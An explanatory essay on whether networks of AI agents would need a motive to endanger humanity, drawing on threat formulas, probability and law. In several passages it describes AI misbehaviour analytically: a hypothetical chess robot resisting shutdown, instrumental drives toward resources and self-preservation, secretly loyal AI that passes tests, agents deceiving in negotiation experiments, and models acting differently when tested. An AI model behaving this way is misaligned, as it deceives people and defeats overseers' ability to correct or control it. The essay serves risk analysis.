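# Would a network of specialised AI systems need a motive to threaten humanity?

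## The question and the terms it depends on

Many researchers, and some heads of AI companies, think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could do enough harm to endanger humanity. A common doubt is whether it would have a motive. A translation system turns French into English, a scheduling system fills a calendar, and a purchasing system compares prices and places orders. None of them has a reason to hurt anyone, so why would a thousand such systems have one once somebody connects them?

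*Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American, accepts that AI brings many risks, including economic disruption and weapons, but draws on neuroscience to question why even a sentient machine would want to take over the world. In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that the fear arises because the word "goals" happens to have two meanings. In his account, evolved creatures have fixed drives that hold in every context and come with a sense of self and an impulse to survive, whereas digital systems have only narrow targets that somebody programmed. He adds that a language model sits idle until someone asks it something.

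That last point now looks less accurate. *The Dot and the Swarm* (Mollick, 2026) describes personal assistants that read their owner's mail in the background and write to the owner unprompted. One noticed that Mollick had put the wrong project number on a permit request to his town, and drafted a correction. Mollick had connected the assistant to his accounts for this kind of purpose, though, so the episode is evidence of initiative but hardly of a drive in Boudry's sense.

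Public concern about groups of AI systems grew in the same year, after one such group attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Roughly 1,200 systems divided up the work, as CBS News (2026) reports in *What is an "AI swarm," and why is it giving tech experts nightmares?* Whether the doubt still holds after such events depends a good deal on what "motive" means and on who or what is supposed to have one.

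### Agents, training and goals

An agent is an AI system that chooses and takes a series of actions to complete a task, usually with software tools. Most current agents are built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces a continuation. A second, ordinary program runs the model in a loop. It passes the model the task and a list of tools, and the model writes either an answer or a request, such as "search for this" or "run this code". The ordinary program carries out the request, adds the result to the text and calls the model again.

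Developers train the model in stages. First they adjust it to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. Later they train it by reward, a stage that goes by the name of reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, and a grader scores each one. The grader may be a person, another model or an automatic check, for instance whether a piece of code passes its tests. In its simplest form the adjustment after each attempt is

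Δθ ∝ (R − b) ∇ log π(y | x)

where θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, π(y | x) for the probability that the model produces attempt y at task x, R for the score of that attempt and b for the average score. Attempts that beat the average become more probable, and attempts that fall short become less so. Everything the designers care about has to enter through R. If an attempt harms a third party and the grader misses it, nothing in the formula counts against that attempt. Nothing in it favours harm for its own sake either.

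A goal is an outcome that a system's behaviour reliably steers towards, even when circumstances change. This definition does not require consciousness. A thermostat meets it in a small way, since it returns the room to 20 degrees whether someone opens a window or lights a stove. A scheduling agent meets it more fully if it still books the meeting after the room becomes unavailable and two guests change their plans. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a guide for organisations that deploy agents, uses "planning" and "pursuing objectives" in a similar way, as established shorthand for what agents do.

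Across how wide a range of circumstances must behaviour stay steady to count as a goal? Boudry distinguishes only between drives that hold everywhere and targets that hold narrowly. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that a goal can depend on context and still be strong enough to be dangerous. In his example of reward-seeking, an agent may pursue a high score very persistently where there is a score to win, but have no such aim in other settings. Boudry may well be right that the targets of today's systems depend on context, but that does not mean they are weak.

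### How developers build networks, and how large the networks are

A network is several AI systems that pass work, information or payments to one another. In one common arrangement, a coordinating agent hands out work to helpers. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a financial report. Agent A asks agent B to find market news and company filings. Agent C extracts revenue and income from the filings, agent D runs code to analyse the trend, and agent A combines the results. Together they can produce a report that none of them could produce alone. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, observes that most set-ups with a coordinator and helpers use helpers that only read or search, because agents that make changes in parallel make small choices that conflict.

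A pipeline fixes in advance how work passes between agents. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) defines it as a directed graph. Each node is an agent, made up of a base model, a prompt (the written instructions for its role) and a set of tools. Each arrow is a rule in ordinary code that determines which agent works next and what text it receives. One agent might draft an answer, another review it and a third format it.

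Agents can also interact with no one in charge of the group. In *Worse Together* (2026), Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues studied agents that each serve a different person and have to share a resource, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. In a pricing game in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three to eight agents played rival sellers, each trying to maximise its own profit. Tomašev and colleagues expect markets in which agents pay one another for skills they lack.

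Products mix these forms. Google's *Swarm (/swarm)*, a feature of its Antigravity programming tool, runs named agents that split a task and coordinate on a shared message board while a verifier checks their work. In tests by Google Research, described in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, agents that worked in parallel without communicating amplified errors by up to 17.2 times, while centralised systems best balanced success with containing errors. Changing how the agents in a network are connected can therefore make it more or less dangerous, even if their goals stay the same.

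Team sizes vary widely. When Mollick asked OpenAI's Codex to brainstorm ideas for his newsletter, it started three agents, and when he sketched three teams in a few sentences, it started thirteen. Anthropic set 45 agents to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, and ran groups of 10 to 80 for twelve hours at a time to write a computer game. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the largest case. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours on a question about the Euler equations of fluid motion, and then a group of around 10,000, running at once, solved the more famous Navier–Stokes problem 88 hours after the first agents started. The agents on that problem sent 2.7 million messages, an average of more than eight a second.

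OpenAI's staff chose the problems, gave different groups of agents different versions of them, moved agents from other work, and used Codex to pass the best ideas between groups. Mollick calls this structure "remarkably thin". People set the aim and changed the direction, but nobody could have read the agents' messages as they were sent.

How specialised are the members of such teams? Often not very. The 10,000 agents all ran on one internal OpenAI model, which the company upgraded along the way. According to *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, most current multi-agent systems use a single base model throughout, so that the "specialists" differ only in their prompts, their tools and their place in the sequence. Its researchers had one agent play all the roles in turn, in a single conversation, and it matched the full team on benchmarks that ranged from coding and mathematics to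 travel planning. The main tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small and by now old model, but the reasoning behind the result is general. The same model with the same instructions and the same preceding text gives the same distribution of outputs, whether or not a programmer has drawn a separate box around it. (The proof assumes that tools behave predictably and that the routing depends only on what is visible in the conversation.)

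Anthropic's game-writing experiment provides similar evidence. Assigning roles to the agents, or naming one of them chief executive in a prompt, made little difference to the result. In an early version, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for their branch of the code.

Some AI systems are specialised in a stronger sense, and Tomašev and colleagues expect more of them because frontier models cost too much for most jobs and cheaper narrow models will do. They cite a forerunner, Eric Drexler's model of AI as a collection of task-bounded services. So "specialised system" covers both a system built for one kind of task and a general system confined to one. The doubt fits the first kind much better. A general model instructed to translate can still write code or draft a threatening letter, and its training, a paragraph of instructions and a list of permissions are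 what keep it to translation.

### What "motive" may mean, and where to look for one

Malice, the desire to harm for its own sake, is the narrowest meaning of "motive". It is common in films, but few people who worry about AI have it in mind. AISafety.info's *Is the worry that AI will become malevolent or conscious?* focuses on indifference instead. An AI system might end up with goals that have little to do with people and harm them because they are in the way, much as building work kills insects that nobody hates.

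A motive, in the strict sense, is a goal that makes harming people worthwhile to whoever holds it, as an end or as a means. Malice is a special case, since a factory owner who dumps solvent into a river to save the disposal fee has a motive without malice. The goal has to conflict with other people's interests in the circumstances at hand, and one that looks harmless in one setting may conflict with them in another.

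People sometimes use "motive" to mean any goal at all. Someone who insists that AI systems do not "want" anything is denying that they have motives even in this broad sense. If that were true, the systems could have neither malice nor conflicting goals. But this denial is also the hardest to defend if having a goal means only steering steadily towards an outcome, which doesn't imply any feeling.

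Where the motive is located matters as much as what kind it is. People usually look for it in a single member of the network, as the doubter does with the translator, but they can also look for it in the network as a whole. Tomašev and colleagues compare groups of agents to corporations, which may have aims distinct from those of the people in them. Hammond, Chan and colleagues warn in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) of dangerous goals "that cannot be ascribed to any individual". Bariach and Law make a related point in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (2026): even if each agent is aligned, meaning that it behaves as its developers or users intend, the collective need not be. Whether a network ever has a goal of its own, rather than a result its members happen to produce, is a separate and difficult question.

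In testimony on openparliament.ca, a witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee dismissed the idea that a narrow AI tool used in a cyberattack would "develop a mind of its own", saying that people run these tools and decide to release them. The witness did not find this reassuring and cited NotPetya, an attack on Ukraine that ended up causing damage worldwide.

An invented case makes it easier to keep kinds and places apart. Suppose that a utility runs a region's water supply with five AI systems, and judges each on its own measure:

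- Forecasting predicts how much water each district will use. Its measure is the gap between forecast and actual use.
- Purchasing buys bulk water, electricity and treatment chemicals, and its measure is the cost per thousand litres.
- Scheduling determines when pumps run and reservoirs fill. The utility looks at how much of the pumping falls in hours of cheap electricity.
- Repairs ranks faults and sends out crews, with jobs closed per week as its measure.
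- Customer payments sends bills and deals with arrears. Its measure is the share of billed money that comes in.

The forecasts go to purchasing and scheduling, scheduling also gets information from repairs about which pipes are out of use, and customers' payments fund purchasing and repairs. The managers know that the purpose of the whole arrangement is for every household to have safe water, but they have not included this in any of the five scores.

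| | One of the five systems | The five taken as one | The people in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malice | No: no measure pays for harm as such | No obvious source for it | Possible: a saboteur or an embittered manager |
| A goal that conflicts with people's interests | Possible: payments cuts off poor households because cut-offs bring in money | Open | Possible: managers put savings ahead of safe pipes |
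| Any goal at all | Yes, if the system keeps its measure up when conditions change | Open: do the five together steer towards anything, such as low cost? | Yes |

The doubter has a strong case in the top left corner, where a thousand such systems would bring no more malice than five. The answer changes one row down. The payments system could shut off a family's water without any ill will, if doing so improved the measure it works to and no rule forbade it. In the right-hand column, the reply "AI has no motive" doesn't answer the concern, because the managers or an intruder can supply one. The middle column can't be settled until there is a way to tell when several systems are steering as one.

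Even if the answer in every cell were "no", some risk would remain. Hammond and colleagues note that in some multi-agent risks, the agents' incompetence or vulnerability matters more than their objectives. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise lists plain failures of agents alongside agents that effectively carry out unintended objectives. Both can do more harm than AI that does not act, because people get fewer chances to step in. If the forecast is too low in a dry August, a hospital may run out of water even though the shortage serves no goal of any single system, the five systems together or anyone at the utility.

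## Capability and intent as the two parts of a threat

Defence analysts have a short formula that seems to support the doubt about motives: threat = capability × intent. If a network of AI systems has no intent, the result is zero, however capable the network becomes. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces the formula to a 1958 paper by the political scientist J. David Singer, where it had a slightly different form:

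Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability × Estimated Intent

If threat is the product of capability and intent, it falls to zero when either does, so a government that feels threatened can try to remove the rival's weapons or the rival's wish to use them. Singer, writing about disarmament during the Cold War, favoured removing the weapons and proposed moving them into the custody of the United Nations. Greenhough notes that the perceived threat instead disappeared when the Soviet Union fell, through a loss of intent rather than capability.

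Later users dropped the words "perception" and "estimated", which changed the formula's meaning. Singer's version describes how threatened a government feels, given what it believes about a rival. The short version looks like a measure of the danger itself. Perceived threat and actual danger can differ greatly. British decision-makers in the 1930s underestimated the scope of Nazi Germany's intentions, but this did not reduce the danger. The political scientist Yarhi-Milo suggests that the twentieth century might have looked very different if they had understood those intentions.

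### Rival states, asteroids and accidental wars

Multiplying capability by intent works quite well for rival states. A friendly country with a large arsenal causes little alarm, and so does a hostile one with no army. Adding the two factors would get both cases wrong. The US Department of Homeland Security's *Risk Lexicon* (DHS, 2010) applies the same two factors to terrorism, as the elements analysts commonly consider when they estimate the likelihood of an attack. By its definitions, a group that wants to attack but lacks the means is an adversary but not yet a threat.

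The two factors influence each other. A state that arms itself out of fear looks more hostile to its neighbour, which then arms as well, so a rise in estimated capability can raise estimated intent. Some theorists don't estimate intent at all. Tang, in *Fear in International Politics*, attributes this approach to offensive realism, a school of thought which holds that states should assume the worst about others' intentions. If a state assumes the worst of every rival, its estimate of the threat from each depends only on that rival's capability.

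The formula fails where nobody is hostile. An asteroid on course for Earth has great destructive power but no intent, so the product is zero, as it is for an epidemic. DHS avoids this problem by distinguishing a threat, which is directed at someone or something, from a hazard, which is a source of harm that is not directed. Analysts who use this distinction can say that an asteroid is not a threat and still build a telescope to look for it. It is a mistake to conclude that something is not dangerous because it is not a threat, and doubters make the same mistake when they argue that AI is not dangerous because it has no motive.

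Accidental war fits the formula less well. Stigler (2016) reports that during the Cuban Missile Crisis President Kennedy put the chance of war with the Soviet Union "between one in three and even", and that some estimates of the dead in a nuclear exchange exceeded 200 million. Neither government was trying to start that war. Both did have a conditional intent, since each was ready to fire if the other fired first. But most of the risk that Kennedy saw came from the chance that misjudgement would trigger that response, and the product of capability and intent has no term for misjudgement.

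### Adding up harm with and without intent

A sum with two parts handles all these cases. Probability theory calls it the law of total probability:

P(harm) = P(intent) × P(harm given intent) + P(no intent) × P(harm given no intent)

"Intent" here means that a person, a single AI system or a network plans the harm or is ready to cause it. The first half of the sum is similar to the old product, except that the chance of success replaces capability. The old product doesn't include the second half.

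Some invented figures show how the two halves compare. Suppose that the chance of intent is 0.01, that harm follows half the time when intent is present, and that it follows with a chance of only 0.02 when intent is absent. Then

P(harm) = 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.005 + 0.0198 = 0.0248

In this example, intent makes harm 25 times as likely, but about four fifths of the danger comes without intent because intent is rare. A proof that nobody could ever have the intent would lower the total risk only from 0.0248 to 0.02.

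DHS uses a calculation of this kind to explain fault trees, which are diagrams that trace a failure back to its possible causes. In its example, there is a 0.05 chance that somebody attempts an attack, a 0.1 chance that the guards fail to stop it, and a 0.3 chance that the security equipment fails. The chance of a successful attack is the product of these, 0.0015. There is also a 0.2 chance that a natural disaster damages the same system. The chance of at least one of the two happening is 1 − (0.8 × 0.9985), or about 0.2012, so the attackers add almost nothing to the total. These figures are invented too, and a real site might face few natural disasters and many attackers. But the calculation puts directed and undirected causes on one scale, which the formula for threats cannot do.

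A sceptic about AI risk should therefore dispute the 0.02. The result depends heavily on it, as the table shows. The other figures stay as they were.

| Chance of harm without intent | Total chance of harm | Share that comes without intent | Total if intent were impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.0248 | 80% | 0.02 |
| 0.005 | 0.0100 | 50% | 0.005 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0051 | 2% | 0.0001 |

Showing that AI systems and their users have no bad intent would cut the danger about fiftyfold in the bottom row, so the doubt about motives would be an excellent argument there but a minor one in the top row.

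In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm, meaning harm on a scale that would significantly damage humanity. They expect severe harm from AI mistakes to be significantly less likely than severe harm from a hostile user or a hostile AI. They define a mistake as a short sequence of outputs that directly causes harm the system did not foresee. For example, an agent running a power grid might overload a line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. Ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, has already made it extremely unlikely that human mistakes cause severe harm, and they think it should work about as well for AI mistakes. They add that severe harm from human mistakes is rare partly because the bar for "severe" is so high.

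This is a reasonable argument, but it covers only part of the 0.02. Harm that arises between many people, organisations and AI systems, with no single one at fault, also happens without intent, but Shah and colleagues treat it separately and leave it out of the paper's scope. Their definition also leaves out errors that build up over a long chain of steps. The comparison with people is weaker where thousands of agents run on the same model, because the copies can all make the same mistake at the same moment, whereas two tired engineers tend to make different mistakes and one may catch the other's. It is unclear how much this matters for the very worst outcomes, because a lack of intent may limit how bad things get.

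### Accident, misuse and structure

Policy writers divide the causes of harm in a way that fits the division of a threat into capability and intent fairly closely. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) wrote that most analysts sorted AI risks into misuse and accidents. In misuse, people use AI unethically, most clearly when they act with malice, as with faked video for political disruption. In an accident, a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that these two classes leave out harm that comes from the structure of a situation, meaning the incentives and pressures under which people act.

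Their historical example is the European railways before the First World War. According to one prominent interpretation, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and so helped to turn a crisis into a general war. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. (Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge.)

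In a second example, one of Uber's self-driving cars accidentally killed a person in early 2018. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, although commentators had blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

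Each view suggests a different remedy. Someone who sees misuse will try to change a malicious person's motives, incentives or access, while someone who sees an accident will look for a more careful or competent engineer. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural view assumes that changing any one person's behaviour would often leave the risk about the same, so the remedy has to be a rule or institution that changes everyone's situation together.

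The 2019 division has no obvious place for an AI system that itself works against people. Shah and colleagues add one by sorting risks according to who, if anyone, has bad intent. This is the user in misuse and the AI system in misalignment, where the system does harm that it knows its developer did not intend. Mistakes and structural risks need no bad intent. Shah and colleagues use "know" very broadly, including cases where training has left a system with something like an instinctive bias, so their misalignment category includes much that a philosopher would hesitate to call intent. They also say that the four categories overlap. An AI system that recruits a criminal to help it copy itself out of a company's computers would be a case of both misuse and misalignment.

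### Grades of fault

The sum treats intent as either present or absent. Criminal lawyers use a finer scale. The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal law in the United States, has four grades of fault, and the managers of the invented water utility can illustrate each of them:

- Purpose: causing the result is the person's conscious object. A manager wants the tenants of one district to leave and has their water cut off.
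- Knowledge: the person is aware that the result is practically certain. A manager who has nothing against the tenants cancels the treatment chemicals to save money, and knows that people will fall ill.
- Recklessness: the person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A manager reads a warning that the forecasts fail in dry summers, and lets the system run the reservoirs anyway.
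- Negligence: the person should be aware of such a risk but is not. A manager never asks what happens when a forecast is wrong.

Recklessness and negligence also require a gross departure from what a law-abiding or reasonable person would do. Offences of absolute liability, which require no proof of fault, rank below all four grades, and plain bad luck ranks below those offences.

In the Code, "intentionally" means the same as "purposely". Strictly, then, only the manager who wants the tenants gone acts with intent. Poisoning them to save on chemicals would go into the "no intent" half of the sum, next to the asteroid. That seems odd, since the manager knows what will happen, and the definition of intent as a plan or readiness to cause an outcome would arguably cover this case too. Recklessness and negligence do belong in that half and may fill much of it, so it can include catastrophes that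 many people could have prevented. One commenter on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes its author to mean that negligent but unintended events could account for most of the probability of an existential catastrophe. Rohin Shah, the first author of the Google DeepMind paper, replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX incidents accidents and still blame Boeing.

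Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that when an AI system does something nobody at the company wanted, a court should look for fault in the decision to deploy it. A developer who releases a powerful system into a high-risk field without adequate safeguards, aware that it may behave unpredictably, could be reckless even if nobody foresaw the particular harm. To show what developers can now be expected to know, Gervais and Nay ran two experiments. In one, AI agents kept pursuing their objective through a series of failures and changed strategy without a person correcting them. In the other, agents resorted to strategic deception in a negotiation. Gervais and Nay note that the tests took place under controlled conditions and don't represent all systems.

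Gervais and Nay argue that a company is more culpable if it knew about a risk. A company that overlooks a risk nobody has documented is at most negligent, but one that goes ahead without safeguards after researchers have published the risk is closer to reckless. Refusing to run the tests may not help, because courts can treat deliberately avoiding knowledge of a risk as equivalent to knowing about it, a doctrine called wilful blindness. This argument concerns how judges could reason. Gervais and Nay want criminal law to remain a backstop, behind civil liability and regulation.

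Lawyers disagree about whether an AI system itself should count as having intent. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, hold that today's AI programs have no intentions in the human sense, and worry that laws that depend on intent could therefore let the programs' users escape liability. They propose two solutions, both with precedents. The law could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does, or it could ignore intention and ask whether the people who designed, trained and used the program took reasonable care. Gervais and Nay reject the view that AI systems cannot have intentions because they lack mental states, and cite Ayres and Balkin as an example of it. They think legal intent has never been simply a description of a mental state, so the law may treat a program's conduct as intentional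 for a particular purpose. Both pairs still hold people and companies responsible, so the dispute makes little difference to who is liable.

Legislators have also avoided the question of AI intent. California's SB 53, a safety law for the most advanced AI, became law on 29 September 2025 with effect from 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Under the law's definition, given in the California State Assembly's *SB 53* analysis, a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Harm on that scale can qualify if an AI model, with no meaningful human oversight, does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, in the version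 that legislators passed in June 2025 and later amended, has a similar test, but covers crimes that require intent, recklessness or gross negligence.

The device lets a regulator act without a theory of machine minds. But anyone applying the Californian test must still imagine a human in the model's place and decide what that human was thinking, because the same physical act can be murder, a lesser crime or an accident depending on the person's state of mind. This guess matters less under the New York wording, which also covers lower degrees of fault.

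### When people supply the intent

So far the figure for intent has included people's intent as well as the network's, but doubts about motives are usually about the AI alone. If "intent" means only the network's own, every harm that people do with the network counts as "no intent", and a sceptic needs that figure to be small even with all misuse included.

Some sceptics accept this openly. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, a journalist's opinion piece, argues that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it, and would not set out to exterminate people. He does not explain why an intelligent AI would value humanity. He is much more worried about people who train AI systems and send them on destructive missions, which a network could carry out without goals of its own.

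Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes the most far-reaching version. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse orders, but AI systems that replace them could obey one leader without exception. In one of the paper's scenarios, a government buys robot soldiers during a crisis with a rival power. Their developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but in the rush nobody specifies which comes first when the two conflict. In some circumstances the robots then carry out illegal orders, including orders that enable a coup. Nobody built malice into the robots, and the head of state need not have planned a coup when the government bought them.

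The water utility has the same problem on a small scale. A manager who wants to punish a district has to find a crew willing to close the valves, and a crew member may refuse or call a newspaper. If the scheduling system operates the valves, the manager only has to change an instruction. The system has no goal hostile to the district before or after the change. Automation can therefore remove a safeguard that nobody designed, which existed because the work required people who could object.

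Forethought adds two dangers. The first is that developers could build AI systems with secret loyalties, which would pass their tests and later serve a hidden master. A company head who has replaced employees with obedient AI could order those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal, and no other person would need to know. The second is that a few people could keep for themselves the best AI for designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening.

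The argument that capability alone is enough rests on the offensive realist's assumption that intent can be taken for granted, in this case because somebody is bound to want to misuse AI once it is capable enough. That assumption is sensible when planning for a widely available system, but it may be badly wrong for a system that only a few people can use. If n people have access and each has an independent chance p of wanting to do great harm, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a million, again an invented figure, that chance is about 0.1% with a thousand users and 63% with a million.

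Shah and colleagues list limiting dangerous capabilities to vetted users among their safeguards. But this gives the few who keep access more power over everybody else. Forethought, which worries about that imbalance, recommends that developers share their strongest capabilities with several independent parties. Sharing with several vetted parties would satisfy both proposals, though the first favours narrower access than the second. How far to go with either depends on whether outsiders or insiders are more likely to intend harm.

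Capability makes a catastrophe possible, but how likely it is depends heavily on access, position and the resistance a system would meet. The nuclear powers have been able for decades to kill hundreds of millions of people, and have not done so. All three of the dangers Forethought described in April 2025 require AI far beyond what existed then, and the first two also require governments or armies to use such systems in key institutions. Franzen expects that people resisting such systems would have comparably powerful AI on their own side.

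Even if a threat requires intent as well as capability, that offers little reassurance, because intent is not fixed in advance. Forethought points out that leaders might consider seizing power only if they see a clear opportunity. An obedient AI workforce would be such an opportunity, so capability may help create the intent to use it.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

AI developers now test for capability and intent separately, under other names. A capability test measures what a model could do if someone directed it at a dangerous task. A test of tendency, usually called an alignment test, examines what the model does when it has some freedom to choose.

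Shah and colleagues explain how Google DeepMind tests its models' capabilities. Staff describe realistic ways a hostile user could cause severe harm and identify the abilities the user would need from the model. They define a threshold at which misuse becomes possible and tie it to a score on a set of tasks. If a model scores below the threshold, the company can argue that it is safe without special safeguards because it cannot do the harm. If it scores above, the company has to show that its safeguards hold up against people who try to get around them.

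On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find previously unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human direction. OpenAI therefore required stronger safeguards. The threshold marks a point at which other people's intent, or the model's own, would become much more dangerous. Neither the classification nor the safeguards depend on what Astra would do if left to itself.

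A positive result in such a test is strong evidence, since a model that has broken into a system is clearly able to do so. A negative result is weaker evidence because it shows only that the testers did not get the model to do it, and Shah and colleagues point out that a real attacker may try much harder. Capability tests were also never meant to catch harm caused by mistakes. A model too weak to plan an attack on a power grid may still overload a line if someone puts it in charge of a grid. Shah and colleagues list better capabilities among the remedies for mistakes. More skill can thus raise the danger from intent while lowering the danger from error, and a single capability score doesn't show which effect is larger.

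To assess a model's tendencies, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November 2026, places alignment testing and close monitoring during internal deployment, before the model goes to outside users. Two days earlier, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* had named four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, that would independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. In a typical alignment test, researchers give a model a task and an opportunity to cheat, deceive or exceed its permissions, and count how often it does so.

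Seeing misbehaviour in a test is again stronger evidence than not seeing it. If a model deceives its users in a test, the tendency exists at least under those conditions. A clean record leaves more room for doubt. If a model misbehaves with probability p in each of n independent trials, the largest p that still gives a 5% chance of a clean record satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p is roughly 3/n. After 3,000 clean trials, the true rate could therefore still be one in a thousand, which would mean a thousand incidents a day in a network that carries out a million tasks daily. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. If the model can tell a test from real use and behaves better in the test, more trials of the same kind won't reveal the difference.

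Both kinds of test also cover only one model at a time. A network can do things that no member does alone, so even if each member scores low on capability and shows no harmful tendency, neither result can be assumed for the network.

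## How a harmless goal can give a reason to do harm

Tests can show that a model is able or inclined to do harm, but they don't explain why a system built for a useful job would have a reason to. Many sceptics, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, think it wouldn't. In *We're told to fear robots*, a Popular Science extract from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker argues that intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, and that the goal itself comes from somewhere else. In humans, natural selection combined intelligence with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources, but an engineer doesn't need to do the same. He says a designed mind could just as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures who use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat.

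Pinker had said much the same in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), where he traced despots and serial killers to testosterone-sensitive circuits in humans. In a 2019 article for Scientific American, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence, like horns, is useful in a fight but doesn't create the wish to start one. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight over mates. LeCun and Zador concluded that artificial intelligence, which never had to evolve, can serve whatever goals people set for it.

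This is a good argument against an inborn wish to dominate. But it leaves open what might follow from the goals that people set.

### From a goal to a reason

The usual reply to the sceptics needs no malice. It distinguishes a final goal, which a system pursues for its own sake, from an instrumental goal, which it pursues because it helps to reach another one. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Almost any final goal can go with a high level of intelligence.
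2. Resources, access and continued operation help to achieve a great many final goals.
3. People hold these things, need them for themselves or are able to take them away.
4. A sufficiently capable system with one of those final goals therefore has a reason to act against people, unless something else in its goal or its situation outweighs that reason.

The orthogonality thesis, named by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is the claim that intelligence and final goals are independent. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the example of a very intelligent machine that cares only about counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. Bostrom allows for some exceptions. For instance, a very simple mind may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that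 urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Pinker's separation of intelligence from motivation is almost the same claim. He validly infers from it that a brilliant machine need not be hostile, and Bostrom, just as validly, that it need not be kind. If both are right, the journalist's argument in the previous section, that an AI intelligent enough to threaten humanity would also value humanity, fails. Bostrom's claim could hold even if there are moral truths, because an agent could be excellent at planning and still fail to grasp them, or have a desire strong enough to override them.

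However, the thesis is only about which combinations are possible, not how likely they are. A developer who trains a system to schedule pumps is more likely to get one that schedules pumps than one that counts sand.

In a March 2008 lecture, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early argument for instrumental goals. He used the example of a chess robot because it sounds harmless. Being switched off would stop the robot playing chess, which is very bad by its own measure, so it will act to prevent it. More computers and energy would help it play, and its goal contains nothing about the people it might hurt in getting them. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016), he added that his nine-year-old nephew understood the logic easily and could explain it to friends.

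Omohundro also gave a reason to expect advanced systems to pursue their goals so consistently. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will spend its money travelling in circles and never improve its position. A system able to change its own program has an incentive to remove such flaws, and if it removed them all, it would act as if it were maximising a single measure of value. Bostrom is more cautious, because removing every inconsistency takes effort, and an agent that does not expect anyone to exploit its inconsistencies has little to gain from removing them all.

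Bostrom's list of instrumental goals includes staying in existence, keeping one's present final goals, improving one's intelligence and technology, and acquiring resources. He dislikes Omohundro's word "drives" because people can pursue an instrumental goal without feeling a drive to do so, as most adults do when they file a tax return. He also notes that software can copy itself, so an agent may have little reason to protect one particular copy as long as others with the same goal carry on. In a network, an agent that lets an operator shut it down may therefore lose nothing in terms of its goal if forty identical agents continue the work.

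*AI prediction case study 5*, an assessment of Omohundro's forecast, finds strong evidence in his paper that a generic AI design could end up with such tendencies, but distinguishes this from the stronger claim that it very likely would. That seems right, because each step of the argument describes a pressure but gives little indication of how strong it is compared with other pressures.

Pinker considered and rejected a version of this reply. In one of the stories he mocks, an AI whose goal is to keep the water behind a dam at a set level floods a town. He calls such stories self-refuting because they require an AI brilliant enough to rewire human brains but too stupid to understand what its users meant. He says that interpreting a speaker's intentions is part of intelligence.

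But if so, by Pinker's own distinction it doesn't settle what the system is motivated to do. The payments system at the invented water utility might correctly predict that the managers would be appalled if it cut off a sick tenant. That prediction won't change its behaviour unless their reaction affects its score or the cut-off would hinder some other goal it has. Pinker's further point, that people would test such a system before giving it control, is better, though its strength depends on how well the tests work.

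### A theorem about keeping options open

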